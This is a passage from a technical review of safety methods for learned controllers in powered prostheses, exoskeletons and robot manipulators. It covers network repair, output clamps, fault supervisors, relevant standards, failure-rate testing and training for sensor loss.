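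The search is slow because each unit in the network either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the solver has to consider many combinations of these states across the network. With 32 units per layer, a repair took an average of two to eight minutes, depending on the limit. With 256 units per layer, the researchers stopped the solver after ten hours and kept the best solution it had found.

A made-up network with one adjustable weight illustrates the effects of a repair. The weight is −2 and multiplies the output of one unit, so an output of 10 gives a command of −20 degrees. The smallest change that brings this command to the limit of −14 degrees is to make the weight −1.4. But if a new input makes the unit output 12, the command is −16.8 degrees and breaks the limit again. The repair also alters harmless commands, such as the one for an output of 5, which changes from −10 to −7 degrees.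 A real network has many more weights, so the optimiser can offset much of this side effect, though not necessarily all of it.

To test the repaired networks, the same healthy person walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, using an adapter that held it beside the natural foot. The extra weight and offset position tend to make walking slower and less symmetrical, so some of the inputs differed from the training data. The commands stayed within the limits. At 100 commands per second, the test produced about 60,000 commands, although consecutive ones were nearly identical. The test involved one person and working sensors, and it measured whether the commands met the limits, not whether the limits prevent falls.

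### Which inputs the guarantee covers

The theorem behind the repair guarantees that, if the optimiser finds a solution, the network meets the limits on the 150 samples used in the repair, because the optimiser rejects any solution that violates them. Majd and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to unseen inputs.

For those inputs, the evidence comes from 2,000 recorded samples that the researchers held back for testing. They compared repair with retraining the network from scratch on corrected data and with fine-tuning the existing network on the corrected samples. They also tried a third kind of limit, meant to keep the ankle from being between 1 and 3 degrees whenever the thigh was between −2 and −0.5 degrees. A prosthetist might set such a limit to avoid postures that strain a patient's joints.

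| Limit | Violations fixed by repair | By retraining | By fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the command | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Change per time step | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Forbidden combination of thigh and ankle angles | 93% | 76% | 72% |

Repair was clearly better than retraining on the forbidden combination, but the walking test did not include that limit. Retraining was nearly as good on the two limits that the test did include. Repair introduced new violations in fewer than 0.2% of the samples that had been safe before.

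A repair can cover more inputs if a verifier checks the result. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a limit throughout a region of inputs. In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2022) add any violations the verifier finds to the repair samples and repeat the repair. If this loop ends, the limit holds throughout the region, but the loop is not guaranteed to end.

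They tested the loop on a range limit and checked a neighbourhood around each of a set of difficult samples. After the second round, 88% of the larger neighbourhoods were free of violations, and after the third round all of them were. This is much stronger than a guarantee for isolated points. A sensor fault could still produce an input outside every neighbourhood, such as readings that show a motionless thigh while the lower leg swings forward.

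### A plain clamp does more for these limits

A clamp outside the network can enforce both walking limits for every input. It first limits the change, then the range:

*c* = previous command + max(−2, min(2, request − previous command))

new command = max(−14, min(24, *c*))

As long as the first command is within the range, every later one meets both limits, whatever number the network produces. The clamp reads no sensors, so a sensor dropout can't disable it. It takes two lines of code and no optimisation. (A missing value needs a separate rule, because some software lets "not a number" pass through such comparisons.)

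The clamp also changes the command as little as possible at each time step. If the correct angle is within the allowed range and the requested angle is outside it, the range limit always moves the command closer to the correct angle.

Repair could help more when the limit is on the rate of change. If the network's command suddenly jumps by 10 degrees, the clamped command takes five time steps to catch up. A repaired network could start the movement earlier, because the optimiser fits the samples before the jump as well as those after it. It might also slow down gradually near the end of the range, where a clamp stops the command abruptly. Majd and colleagues found that the repaired network gave smoother commands than the original, but they did not compare it with a clamped network, so the advantage over a clamp is plausible but untested.

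Neither method handles the forbidden combination of angles perfectly. A clamp would move a request of 1.9 degrees to 1 and a request of 2.1 degrees to 3, so a tiny change in the request could make the ankle jump. The output of a network like this one varies continuously with its input, so it can't jump across the gap. If it gives 0 degrees for one input in the restricted thigh range and 4 degrees for another, some input between them must give 2 degrees, which is forbidden. To meet the limit for every input, the network would have to keep the ankle on the same side of the gap whenever the thigh was in that range.

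For the two simpler limits, the sensible design is probably to repair or retrain the network and clamp its output. The network then follows the limits smoothly in normal walking, and the clamp corrects any command that still violates them.

### Within limits and still falling

Suppose the thigh sensor drops out while the ankle is at 10 degrees, and the network outputs a command of −20 degrees in response. Negative angles point the toes down. The clamp lets the command fall by 2 degrees per time step, to 8, 6, 4 and so on. After 12 time steps, the command reaches −14 degrees and stays there.

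Every command was within the limits, and the whole movement took 0.12 seconds. If the foot was in the air with the lower leg upright, a toe 20 cm in front of the ankle is now about 8 cm lower and will probably catch on the ground. If the foot was carrying the user's weight, the ankle has pushed the lower leg backwards at the wrong moment. The user may fall in either case.

A tighter limit would slow the error down, but it would also slow normal walking. Spreading this movement over half a second would require a limit of about 0.5 degrees per time step, and the tightest rate limit that Majd and colleagues tried, in simulation, was 1.5 degrees. A single limit is unlikely to allow a fast enough push-off and still give the user time to react to a fault.

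The supervisor could instead treat several clamped commands in a row as a sign of a possible fault, since a network that normally respects the rate limit rarely needs clamping. If it started the fallback after three, the command in this example would have reached only 4 degrees. The ankle could then move slowly to a neutral angle and hold it, much like a prosthetic foot without a motor. Counting clamped commands would miss a fault that makes the network's commands drift towards −14 degrees by 1 degree at a time, so the supervisor would also need to check the inputs, as the detectors for prosthetic hands do.

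### Limits on heel pressure

A clamp can limit only the quantities that the controller sets. The pressure under the heel depends on the ankle command, but also on how the user moves over the next few tenths of a second. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) extends repair to quantities that the controller only partly determines.

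One network outputs the next 30 ankle angles, and another predicts the resulting leg movement and heel pressure. The repair adds a penalty whenever the predicted pressure exceeds 50 newtons per square centimetre, then trains the ankle network again. If any training sample still breaks the limit, the penalty increases and the process repeats. This method can change every layer at once. The final check covers only the training samples and relies on predicted pressures.

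In the walking test, again with one person, the measured heel pressure stayed below the limit, even with a version of the network that received no pressure readings. That version had never used those readings, so the test doesn't show what happens when a network loses a signal it relies on. In a separate test, the researchers limited the change in the command to 5 degrees per time step, and the ankle stayed within that limit too.

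The repairs also increased the error in the ankle angle on recorded samples that had been safe beforehand. It rose by 2% with the pressure limit, 7% with the rate limit, and 30% in the version without pressure readings. A clamp would have left all those commands unchanged. The repairs also depend on good predictions. The researchers repaired a simulated hospital robot in the same way, and with a poorer collision predictor most of its commands remained safe, but it reached its goal less often.

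Another option is to use predictions while the device is running, as in the model-based safety filters for wheeled robots. Clark and Ben Amor, two members of the group, had already done this with a learned model of walking and jumping. In *Learning Ergonomic Control in Human–Robot Symbiotic Walking* (2022), they report that choosing ankle movements this way reduced the vertical force on the knee by 16% in jumping tests.

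### Tuning a powered knee within bounds

Limits can also apply to learned software that never commands a motor. Many powered knees use the same spring-and-damper rule as the Chicago leg, with three settings for each phase of the step. A step with four phases therefore has 12 settings, which prosthetists can spend hours adjusting for each user.

Reinforcement learning can automatically tune the settings of a knee controller by trial and error. The software changes the settings, measures how far the knee's movement is from a target, and learns which changes reduce the difference. A conventional controller still moves the knee from moment to moment, so a bad output from the learned tuner can affect the knee only through the settings.

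The original study, *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* (Wen, Brandt and colleagues), tested such a tuner on one able-bodied person and one person with an amputation, both walking on a treadmill at a fixed speed. The tuner reached the target movement after an average of 300 strides, or about 10 minutes. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the preset target with the movement of the user's other knee and tested this on two able-bodied people.

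*Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes a tuner with a fallback. Before each trial, the experimenters confirmed that the participant could walk on the initial settings without holding the handrail. The tuner then adjusted the settings every four strides, with a cap on each change. If the peak knee angle in any phase was more than 12 degrees from its target, the software restored the initial settings. The researchers chose 12 degrees because it covers two standard deviations of the variation between people in normal walking.

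Two able-bodied men and two men with above-knee amputations took part. Tuning took much less walking when the tuner had already been trained on the participant's own earlier data. One able-bodied man needed 39 to 43 updates instead of 94 to 126, and one of the men with an amputation needed 28 instead of 53. The other man with an amputation started with a tuner trained on someone else's data and needed 72 updates, or about nine minutes of walking.

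His trial also showed that a reset does not correct the tuner. The tuner made the settings worse until the error reached the bound, the software restored the initial settings, and the same tuner began to make them worse again. Jäger's delivery robot probably had a similar problem when its supervisor returned control to a faulty controller. In the ankle trial, the cycle ended because the software was also retraining the tuner from the new data. Without retraining, a supervisor should probably stop the tuning after two or three resets and leave the initial settings in place.

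### The commercial successor

Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) applied the same learning method to Össur's Power Knee in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*. Two of the researchers work for Össur. The tuner could change only the four settings available to prosthetists, such as how far the knee bends in swing, and Össur's own controller still ran the knee.

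Each setting runs from 0 to 1, and the software clamps it to that range. The tuner could change a setting by at most 0.15 every six strides, so it needed at least seven updates to move one from one end of the range to the other. The clamp is much safer here than on the ankle, where a bad command can cross the whole range in a fifth of a second. Someone watching the user walk has time to notice the settings getting worse and stop the tuning.

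The researchers first trained the tuner on data from one non-disabled man on a treadmill. Three other non-disabled men then used the knee with an adapter on a 5-metre walkway, stopping and turning at each end. One of the three did two trials with different targets. The tuner reached its target in all four trials, after 8 to 18 updates and 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. On average, the errors in the four measured knee angles fell by 64% to 90%.

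Nobody fell, but one participant stumbled in both of his trials. One stumble raised the error in his peak knee angle during stance to about 14 degrees. Li and colleagues' rule would have restored the initial settings at that point. Liu and colleagues describe no such rule, and the error fell again by the next update. A large error can come from a single misstep, so a reset sometimes discards settings that did not cause the error.

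The results are promising for fitting a knee in a clinic, but none of the participants had an amputation. Success meant reaching knee angles the researchers had chosen, which may not be best for a given user. The tuner also ignored strides when the participant was starting, stopping or turning, so it could not respond to settings that caused problems only in those strides.

### When the tuner's sensor fails

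None of the knee studies describes a test with a faulty sensor. On Li and colleagues' prototype, a single sensor measures the knee angle for both the tuner and the spring-and-damper controller. If that sensor gradually drifts by 5 degrees, the tuner masks the drift, as any feedback loop can, and the reset never triggers because the measured error stays well below the 12-degree threshold.

If the same sensor's reading drops to zero mid-swing, the measured error is large enough to trigger a reset. But the tuner averages the knee's movement over four strides, which took about seven seconds at the participants' walking speed. The spring-and-damper controller uses the false angle immediately and may apply the wrong torque within the same stride. Restoring the initial settings wouldn't correct this, because the controller would still calculate torque from the failed sensor.

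## Exoskeletons: when stopping is not safe

A person who trips on a faulty prosthesis can still use their other leg to catch themselves, but a person with a complete spinal cord injury controls neither leg. When they stand in an exoskeleton, its motors hold up their whole body. Most of these devices require crutches, which also give the user some way to recover. In *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users*, Fasola, Baud and colleagues (2020) describe an exoskeleton that balances by itself and leaves the user's hands free. Their major safety concern is that it has no stable position. If it fails, the user falls and has no crutches to recover with.

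### Standing on rounded soles

The exoskeleton, TWIICE One, has a motor at each hip and knee, and its ankles are locked. Its soles curve from heel to toe with a radius of 0.65 m. The user's centre of mass is higher above the ground than this radius, so the user topples unless the controller keeps correcting their balance.

The conventional controller estimates how far the centre of mass has moved from the middle of the foot, then bends or straightens the knees to roll the soles and bring the point of contact back under the body. The estimate depends on the joint angles and a single motion sensor in the left foot. If the centre of mass is 1 m above the floor, an error of 1 degree in the foot's angle shifts the estimate by 1.7 cm. With the gain used in the tests, that shift changes the commanded knee angle by about 7 degrees. A clamp limits the command to between 2 and 40 degrees, but this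 does not ensure that the user stays upright.

Locking every joint would help only briefly. In a rough calculation that treats the body as a rigid pole with its mass 1 m up, a lean of half a degree grows to 10 degrees in about two seconds, and by then the user has rolled to the end of the sole.

Flat soles would make locking the joints much safer. Fasola and colleagues calculate that flat feet of the same length could passively resist a horizontal push of 70 newtons. They chose curved soles mainly so that the user can walk by rolling over the locked ankles. The design therefore gives up a safe state for standing in exchange for better walking.

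The researchers tested two controllers with one woman who has a complete spinal cord injury. The extended version adapts to a lasting load and can also bend the hips.

| Test | Simple controller | Extended controller |
|---|---|---|
| Short pushes and pulls | 74 | 63 |
| Falls that began after them | 4 | 7 |
| Average recovery time | 2.95 s | 5.49 s |
| Largest steady push from behind | 14 N | 75 N |
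| Heaviest barbell lifted | None (failed at 2 kg) | 6 kg |

Two spotters stood within reach to catch her. The researchers did not use a safety harness because its cable would have disturbed her balance and probably made the results look better.

The extended controller handled steady loads far better but recovered more slowly from sudden ones. A supervisor could perhaps switch to the simple controller after a sudden push, but this would not help with a sensor fault because both controllers read the same sensor in the left foot.

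### Keep balancing, or cushion the fall

Fasola and colleagues propose two remedies but tested neither. The first is to build the exoskeleton so that it keeps working after a failure. Their example is the Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that also has to balance actively and has redundant sensors, control electronics and motor windings.

A supervisor that compares two sensors can only detect that they disagree, but with a third it can usually trust the two that agree. TWIICE One already has a second motion sensor in the trunk, which an earlier version of the controller used to balance the device without a user. A supervisor could calculate the foot's angle from the trunk's angle and the joint angles. The trunk vibrates more than the foot, so this estimate would be poorer, but it might be good enough to keep the user standing while someone brings a chair.

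Redundant parts protect against broken hardware, but they do little against a controller that makes the wrong decision. If three computers run the same neural network on the same readings, all three will make the same mistake, so a vote between them will not detect it.

The second remedy is an airbag that inflates when the device detects a fall, an idea from a patent by the exoskeleton company ReWalk. Because it responds to the fall itself, it could also protect the user after a software error that nobody foresaw. It would need its own sensor and power supply to avoid a common-cause failure. It would also have to cover falls in more than one direction, because in some falls with the extended controller, the user tipped backwards after a push from behind.

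High damping, the fallback in many prosthetic knees, would slow the folding of the legs but would not stop the body from toppling.

### From a retry to an emergency stop

Other exoskeleton supervisors do use a stop as their last fallback. *A Hierarchical FSM–BT Control Architecture for a Passive/Active Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Chávez-Reynoso, Barrios-Aranibar and Patiño-Escarcina, September 2026) describes one for SARA, a leg exoskeleton with eight motors that is still in development. A conventional controller moves the joints. Above it, a state machine with nine states selects the device's mode, such as passive exercise, active assistance or emergency stop.

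Within a mode, the software chooses its next action using a behaviour tree, a branching list of checks and actions that it works through 50 times per second. In one type of branch, each step must succeed before the next can begin, so designers can put the safety checks first and have the software reach the assistance step only if they pass. In another type, the software tries the options in order until one works.

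| Condition | Threshold | First response | If the problem persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint close to its limit | Within 5° | Block movement towards the limit | Emergency stop |
| Unexpected resistance | Above 12 Nm | Reduce or hold assistance | Emergency stop |
| Orientation sensors disagree | More than 5° | Read the sensors again | Recovery state |
| User unstable | More than 10° from expected orientation | Pause and check again | Recovery state, or emergency stop if critical |
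| Communication lost | 50 ms, or three lost packets in a row | Retry | Recovery state, emergency stop or fault state |

The behaviour tree tries up to twice to recover from faults that may clear up. If both attempts fail, the state machine tries once more in its recovery state. A critical condition confirmed by four consecutive checks triggers an emergency stop without any recovery attempt. An external emergency-stop command takes effect immediately.

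Chávez-Reynoso and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with no hardware and no people. They compared it with a state machine alone and a behaviour tree alone in 360 trials of eight seconds each:

| | State machine alone | Behaviour tree alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 89.2% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Recovery from temporary faults | 59% | 81% | 94% |
| Average time to enter emergency stop | 160 ms | 72 ms | 72 ms |

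The behaviour tree responds faster than the state machine because it checks for danger every 20 milliseconds instead of every 100. At its fastest, the simulated knee should turn at about 39 degrees per second. At that speed, it moves 2.8 degrees in the 72 milliseconds the behaviour tree takes to respond and 6.2 degrees in the 160 milliseconds the state machine takes, so only the behaviour tree responds within the 5-degree margin before the joint limit. Both response times are measured up to the moment the software enters the emergency-stop state. The simulation leaves out the brakes and the time the legs need to come to rest, so a real exoskeleton would use up more of the margin.

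The injected faults were also easy to recognise. For example, the orientation sensors' readings differed by 7 degrees, and the threshold was 5. A sensor that drifted by 4 degrees would never reach it. The researchers describe their thresholds as simulation settings without clinical validation.

The sequence ends with an emergency stop, which can reasonably be assumed safe for a patient whose weight hangs from a support frame. On a freestanding exoskeleton like TWIICE One, however, the stop would cause a fall. It might be better to end by lowering the user into a chair, provided there is one behind them and enough sensors still work.

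Blocking commands when data are missing relies on a similar assumption. In *Development and Validation of a Modular Sensor-Based System for Gait Analysis*, Marinou, Kourouma and Mombaur (2025) built pressure-sensing insoles and force-sensing crutches for exoskeletons. Fuzzy rules estimate the gait phase from the insoles, and if data from any required sensor arrive too late, the software blocks control actions based on the incomplete data. This is a good rule before a step begins, but halfway through a step the exoskeleton still needs a command to bring the foot down, perhaps the rest of a stored movement. The three able-bodied people who tested the sensors took an average of 3.3 seconds per step in the exoskeleton, so a dropout would often happen mid-step. The researchers have not yet used the system to control an exoskeleton.

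The timeout would not catch a pressure sensor that keeps sending zeros on time, but the fuzzy rules might. The software adds up how well the readings match each of eight gait phases. A total well below 1 suggests an abnormal step, and a total above 1 suggests conflicting readings. A supervisor could also use this total to detect faults, though it might reject the unusual steps of a user with an impaired gait.

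### A supervisor with neural networks inside

In the leg exoskeletons, people wrote the rules for both the controller and the supervisor. *Design, Development, and Testing of an Intelligent Wearable Robotic Exoskeleton Prototype* (Vélez-Guerrero, Callejas-Cuervo and Mazzoleni, 2021) describes a 988-gram device that uses neural networks for both. It bends and straightens the elbow during rehabilitation exercises, and a network controls its motor.

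The supervisor has three stages. A speech-recognition network recognizes commands, including one that shuts the device down. Other networks check recordings of the user's heart, muscle and brain activity for fatigue. The last stage is an ordinary comparison with the limits in the user's profile.

These stages check a command before it reaches the network that drives the motor, so they can't correct that network's mistakes. Instead, two small processors between the network and the motor apply fixed rules that reject angles and speeds outside the set limits. Locking pins in the hinge can also block the joint, but their use is optional.

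The voice stop is a learned safety function that can fail because of something as ordinary as fan noise. The main processor reached about 60 °C under heavy load, so the researchers tried a cooling fan, but its noise interfered with the microphone. The noise would not affect a physical button, but the user would need to be able to reach it with the other hand.

The fatigue detector is less risky because the supervisor can reduce the range of movement when it detects tired muscles, but can never extend it beyond the fixed limits. If the detector misses the fatigue, those limits still apply. In one laboratory demonstration, the supervisor held the elbow within a range that it could narrow further. In another, the motion-capture system sent commands for extreme angles, and the elbow moved only to the edge of the permitted range. Both demonstrations concerned the limits, and Vélez-Guerrero and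 colleagues say that speech recognition still needs extensive testing and fatigue detection needs further study.

A false alarm on this device interrupts an exercise, but one that switched off the motors on TWIICE One would drop the user. At one such alarm per ten hours of use, a person who stood for an hour a day would fall about every ten days. A learned detector on TWIICE One should therefore trigger only responses that are safe even if the alarm is false, such as a warning or a switch to a backup sensor.

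### Eighty failures and four layers

Developers need a systematic way to find hazards like these before anyone wears the device. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* (Schrade, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2018) describes one for a 35 kg exoskeleton that people with paralysed legs use with crutches. Its controller is conventional and replays stored movements when the user presses a button.

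They used failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list everything that could go wrong and rate each item for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. To make the list as complete as possible, they considered the device from the viewpoints of the user, the supporting staff and the engineers. They then listed system failures that could harm someone, and worked backwards from possible injuries to the parts that could cause them.

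In a common form of the method, engineers multiply ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A frozen knee sensor might score 9, 3 and 8 out of 10, which gives 216. Adding a second sensor might lower the detection score to 2 and the product to 54. Any resulting injury would be just as severe, so the lower number is justified only if the device can respond safely once it detects the fault.

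The team analysed more than 80 possible failures and carried out more than 100 tests. For example, they checked that the mechanical stops could withstand twice the motors' nominal torque. They divided the protections into three technical layers and treated the staff as a fourth:

| Layer | Protection |
|---|---|
| Software | Compares redundant sensors, checks that the joints move as commanded, monitors the battery, and limits angles, speed and torque |
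| Electronics | Powers the motors and computers separately, with two emergency buttons that cut motor power |
| Mechanics | Stops the joints from overextending, and provides handles for the staff |
| Staff | Catch the user, stop the device and guide it to the ground |

The software checks run in the low-level controller, so engineers can change the walking movements set at a higher level without rewriting the checks. The same arrangement would suit a learned controller. But Schrade and colleagues warn that it would be harder to test an adaptive controller and show that it is safe, because its behaviour is more complex.

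The emergency buttons cut the motor power, which makes the exoskeleton collapse, so they are safe only if helpers are there to lower it and the user gently to the ground. The helpers practised this several times with an able-bodied person in the device before working with the two paraplegic users. The computers have a separate power supply and keep recording after the motors stop, so the engineers can investigate the cause afterwards.

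In 95 one-hour training sessions, neither user fell, but staff prevented three falls when a user lost balance. This is good evidence for the system with trained helpers on both sides, but much weaker evidence for the technical layers alone, which are all a home user would have.

### What the standards require

Three international standards cover much of this topic. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, is in its third edition, with amendments from 2012 and 2020. Its central rule is that a device must not pose an unacceptable risk in normal use or after any single fault, such as a broken wire or a failed protective part.

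The rule does not require a device to switch off. IEC 60601-1 also uses the term "essential performance" for a clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Holding the user up would presumably count as essential performance for a freestanding exoskeleton, so cutting the power would be the wrong response to a single fault. The designer would need redundancy or a way to protect the user during a fall.

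A learned controller makes faults harder to count. If a network gives a bad command several times a day, those commands are arguably part of normal use. A failure of the supervisor is then the single fault, and the next bad command reaches the motor unchecked. To satisfy the rule, the designer would need another protection behind the supervisor, or at least a way to detect its failure before the next bad command. Hidden faults matter for the same reason, because if a backup sensor has already failed unnoticed, one more fault can cause a fall.

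IEC 80601-2-78 adds particular requirements for medical robots that physically interact with patients to support or restore movement. IEC (2024) publishes the current version, which combines the 2019 text with an amendment from March 2024, and a second edition is in development. It does not apply to every device with a similar controller:

| Device | Standard |
|---|---|
| Medical exoskeleton for rehabilitation or to compensate for paralysis | IEC 80601-2-78 |
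| Prosthetic leg or hand | ISO 22523 |
| Electric wheelchair | ISO 7176 |
| Personal care robot without a medical purpose | ISO 13482 |

ISO 13482 dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO listed a second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The draft widens the title to service robots, accounts for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety, which concerns systems that must respond correctly to faults. It excludes medical uses, so it would not cover TWIICE One as a device for paralysis.

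Functional-safety documents give more direct advice about AI. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, describes designs in which a supervision function keeps an AI component within safe limits, or a detector switches to a backup. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. By that advice, a conventional supervisor over a learned controller is easier to justify than the elbow exoskeleton's speech-recognition stop.

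### How many faultless steps are enough

A developer still has to show that the finished device rarely fails, and testing alone takes a very long time. If each step has a probability *p* of failure and the steps are independent, the probability of *n* steps without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

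*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 steps, the device needs to take about 300,000 steps without a failure. This takes 167 days at 1,800 steps a day. At the 3.3 seconds per step that Marinou and colleagues measured, it takes 278 hours of continuous walking, nearly three times the total length of the VariLeg training sessions. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 474,000 steps.

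One failure in 100,000 steps might still be too many. A user who takes 1,800 steps a day would have one about every eight weeks. If each failure caused a fall, few people would accept that rate from a device they used at home.

The same formula gives upper bounds on the failure rates in the smaller trials. In the SARA simulation, the combined design reached the stop state in time in all 30 emergency-stop trials, but it could still fail to do so in up to 9.5% of such faults. VariLeg had no falls in 95 sessions with staff present, which is compatible with a fall in up to 3.1% of such sessions. If the three prevented falls count as failures of the exoskeleton and its user, the upper bound rises to about 8%.

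These bounds are optimistic because real steps are not independent. A cable that breaks after 400,000 bends will show no failures in the first 300,000. Steps taken by one careful person on a smooth floor are also much weaker evidence than steps taken by ten people on pavements and stairs. If engineers retrain a learned controller, the earlier steps were taken with a different controller, so the count may have to start again. As a precaution, Schrade and colleagues had able-bodied people test the exoskeleton after each hardware or software change.

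Fault injection can shorten the test for sensor failures. Suppose maintenance records show that a sensor fails at most once in 10,000 steps. To keep the rate of harmful failures to at most one in 100,000 steps, the supervisor may mishandle no more than one fault in ten. Thirty injected faults without a harmful result would show this at 95% confidence, if the injected faults resemble real ones. Testing only with cables pulled out, for example, reveals little about how the supervisor handles drift. False alarms need separate tests, as do bad commands from a learned controller whose sensors are working.

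For a device with no safe stop, the first of those trials should not involve a person. Fasola's group ran the simple balance controller on an empty exoskeleton before anyone wore it, and a weighted dummy can fall 30 times without anyone being injured.

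## Robots trained to work through sensor loss

An exoskeleton like TWIICE One can't safely stop when a sensor fails, so its best response may be to keep going. Engineers can prepare a learned controller for sensor loss by removing or corrupting some of its inputs during training, which forces it to learn the task with the remaining inputs.

The strongest argument for fault training is that it can preserve function where no safe stop exists, for example by letting a controller finish a step without the failed sensor. It can also avoid the abrupt change when a fallback takes over, which Ottobock warns can cause a fall. If the controller can handle a fault without first identifying it, the user doesn't have to wait while a detector checks whether a reading has frozen.

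Most of the evidence comes from robot arms and hands that people don't wear. Researchers can test these much more freely because a dropped bottle does less harm than a person falling, but the success rates don't apply to a prosthetic leg.

### Removing the input a robot relies on most

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, October 2026) describes a two-armed robot that learned six tasks from human demonstrations. Its neural network receives images from three cameras, a written instruction, and the motor currents, which reveal contact with objects. The network plans a short batch of movements at a time. After ordinary training, it relied mainly on the images.

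The method repeatedly removes whichever type of input the network currently relies on most. The software adds up the network's attention weights, the numbers it uses to weigh its inputs, for each type of input and divides by the total. This gives each type a share *p* between 0 and 1. In the next training step, the software sets the type with the largest share to zero in randomly selected training examples, with a probability that rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends.

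Training also rewards an even spread of attention, measured by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

With three types of input, *H* is 1.10 if the shares are equal and only 0.23 if images have 95% and the other two split the rest evenly.

The software targets different inputs as the network learns. While it was removing inputs, it selected the images in 51% of steps, the motor currents in 45% and the instruction in 5%. By the end of training, the shares were 37% for the images, 34% for the currents and 29% for the instruction.

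The researchers then tested each task five times. Each time the network planned a new batch of movements, it had a 10% chance of losing all three camera inputs.

| Training | Successes with all images | Successes with interrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted removal | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random removal | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The gap between 2 and 15 successes is too large to attribute to chance, but five trials are too few to compare individual tasks closely. The version with random removal also lacked the entropy reward, so the choice of target may not explain all of its poor performance.

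Targeted removal may have made precise work harder. Even with working cameras, the robot trained this way never closed a zip, while the ordinary version did so in three of five trials. The training also did not eliminate sudden movements. When a batch planned without images arrived, the commands changed on average 2.3 times as much as for other batches, compared with 3.1 times after ordinary training.

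The test also used the easiest form of the fault. The software set the image inputs to zero, as in training, but a broken camera might send a black picture or repeat an old one. The robot would then need a fault detector to set the inputs to zero. Shikada and colleagues did not test a camera that stayed off.

### Black images and frozen images

A frozen camera image can impair a learned controller much more than a black one. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two learned robot controllers, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn images and instructions into movements. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes and GR00T in 51.6% when the camera overlooking the scene went black, but both succeeded in fewer than 10% when its image froze.

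When the camera on the robot's wrist froze, the commands for the first 20 steps almost matched those with a working camera. After 50 steps, the two sets of commands pointed in largely unrelated directions. A supervisor that monitored only the commands would therefore detect nothing unusual at first.

A frozen camera image was also more dangerous than a black one. When π0.5 lost its wrist camera at the start of one set of tasks, it succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with a black image and in none with a frozen one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps in 36% of the episodes with a frozen image, but in none with a black one.

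Success rates alone are weak evidence of safety. Training with black images raised the success rate in some conditions, but it could also increase unintended contact. A feeding robot that delivers the spoon more often but also bumps into the user more often is not clearly safer. Without this training, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten real-robot trials with a black scene camera, but it made unintended contact in two of those nine.

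How well a controller works after losing a sensor also depends on its other sensors. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes if it received readings of the robot's current state, such as its joint positions. A version trained without those readings dropped it in 28.7%.

### Robot hands with faulty joints

Two studies from 2026 trained robot hands on actuator faults, in which a joint fails to carry out its command but the sensors keep working. The results are useful evidence about fault training in general, but they don't show that a controller can manage without a sensor.

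*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes one network that grasps objects with many combinations of robot arm and hand. The researchers trained it in simulation on 18 combinations and held back six other combinations of the same arms and hands. They then introduced a fault by setting the command for one hand joint to zero throughout each grasp, and also tried including such faults in the training.

| Measure | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
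|---|---|---|
| Success lost to the fault, known combinations | 7.27 percentage points | 5.12 percentage points |
| Success on unfamiliar combinations | 51.18% | 34.75% |

Fault training improved results by about 2 percentage points on known combinations but worsened them by about 16 on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers left it out of the final design. A similar trade-off could arise in a prosthesis if training with faults made its controller worse at adapting to a new user.

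Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, tried to protect normal performance by leaving the original controller unchanged. A second network compares the commanded joint positions with the measured ones and adds corrections. Commands range from −1 to 1, and a correction can use only the range between the original command and the limit. For example, if the original command is 0.6, a correction of half the range above it gives 0.8.

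The hand's task was to keep turning a cube. In simulation, the researchers injected six kinds of fault, such as a locked joint, a delayed command or a constant offset, into one joint at a time. A trial succeeded if the hand kept hold of the cube and continued turning it for ten seconds after the fault began.

| Controller | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.46% | 87.73% |
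| Trained directly on the faults | 99.23% | 87.98% |
| Original plus corrections | 99.11% | 91.26% |

Training directly on the faults barely improved on the original controller, while the corrections gained 3.5 percentage points. The test used fault severities from the training range, and Deng and colleagues make no claim about more severe faults, several faulty joints or physical damage. They also ran the controllers on a real hand with faults injected in software, but measured only joint and cube movement, without recording drops.

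As with the fuzzy-supervised rehabilitation mechanism, a frozen position sensor could make this design correct an error that doesn't exist.

### Forty soft sensors on a simulated leg

Engineers can also combine fault training with a fault detector. *Versatile graceful degradation framework for bio-inspired proprioception with redundant soft sensors* (Sugiyama, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2025) does this for soft sensors, whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. These sensors are fragile, and a torn one can give the same reading as a healthy one on a longer muscle, so a simple range check would miss the damage.

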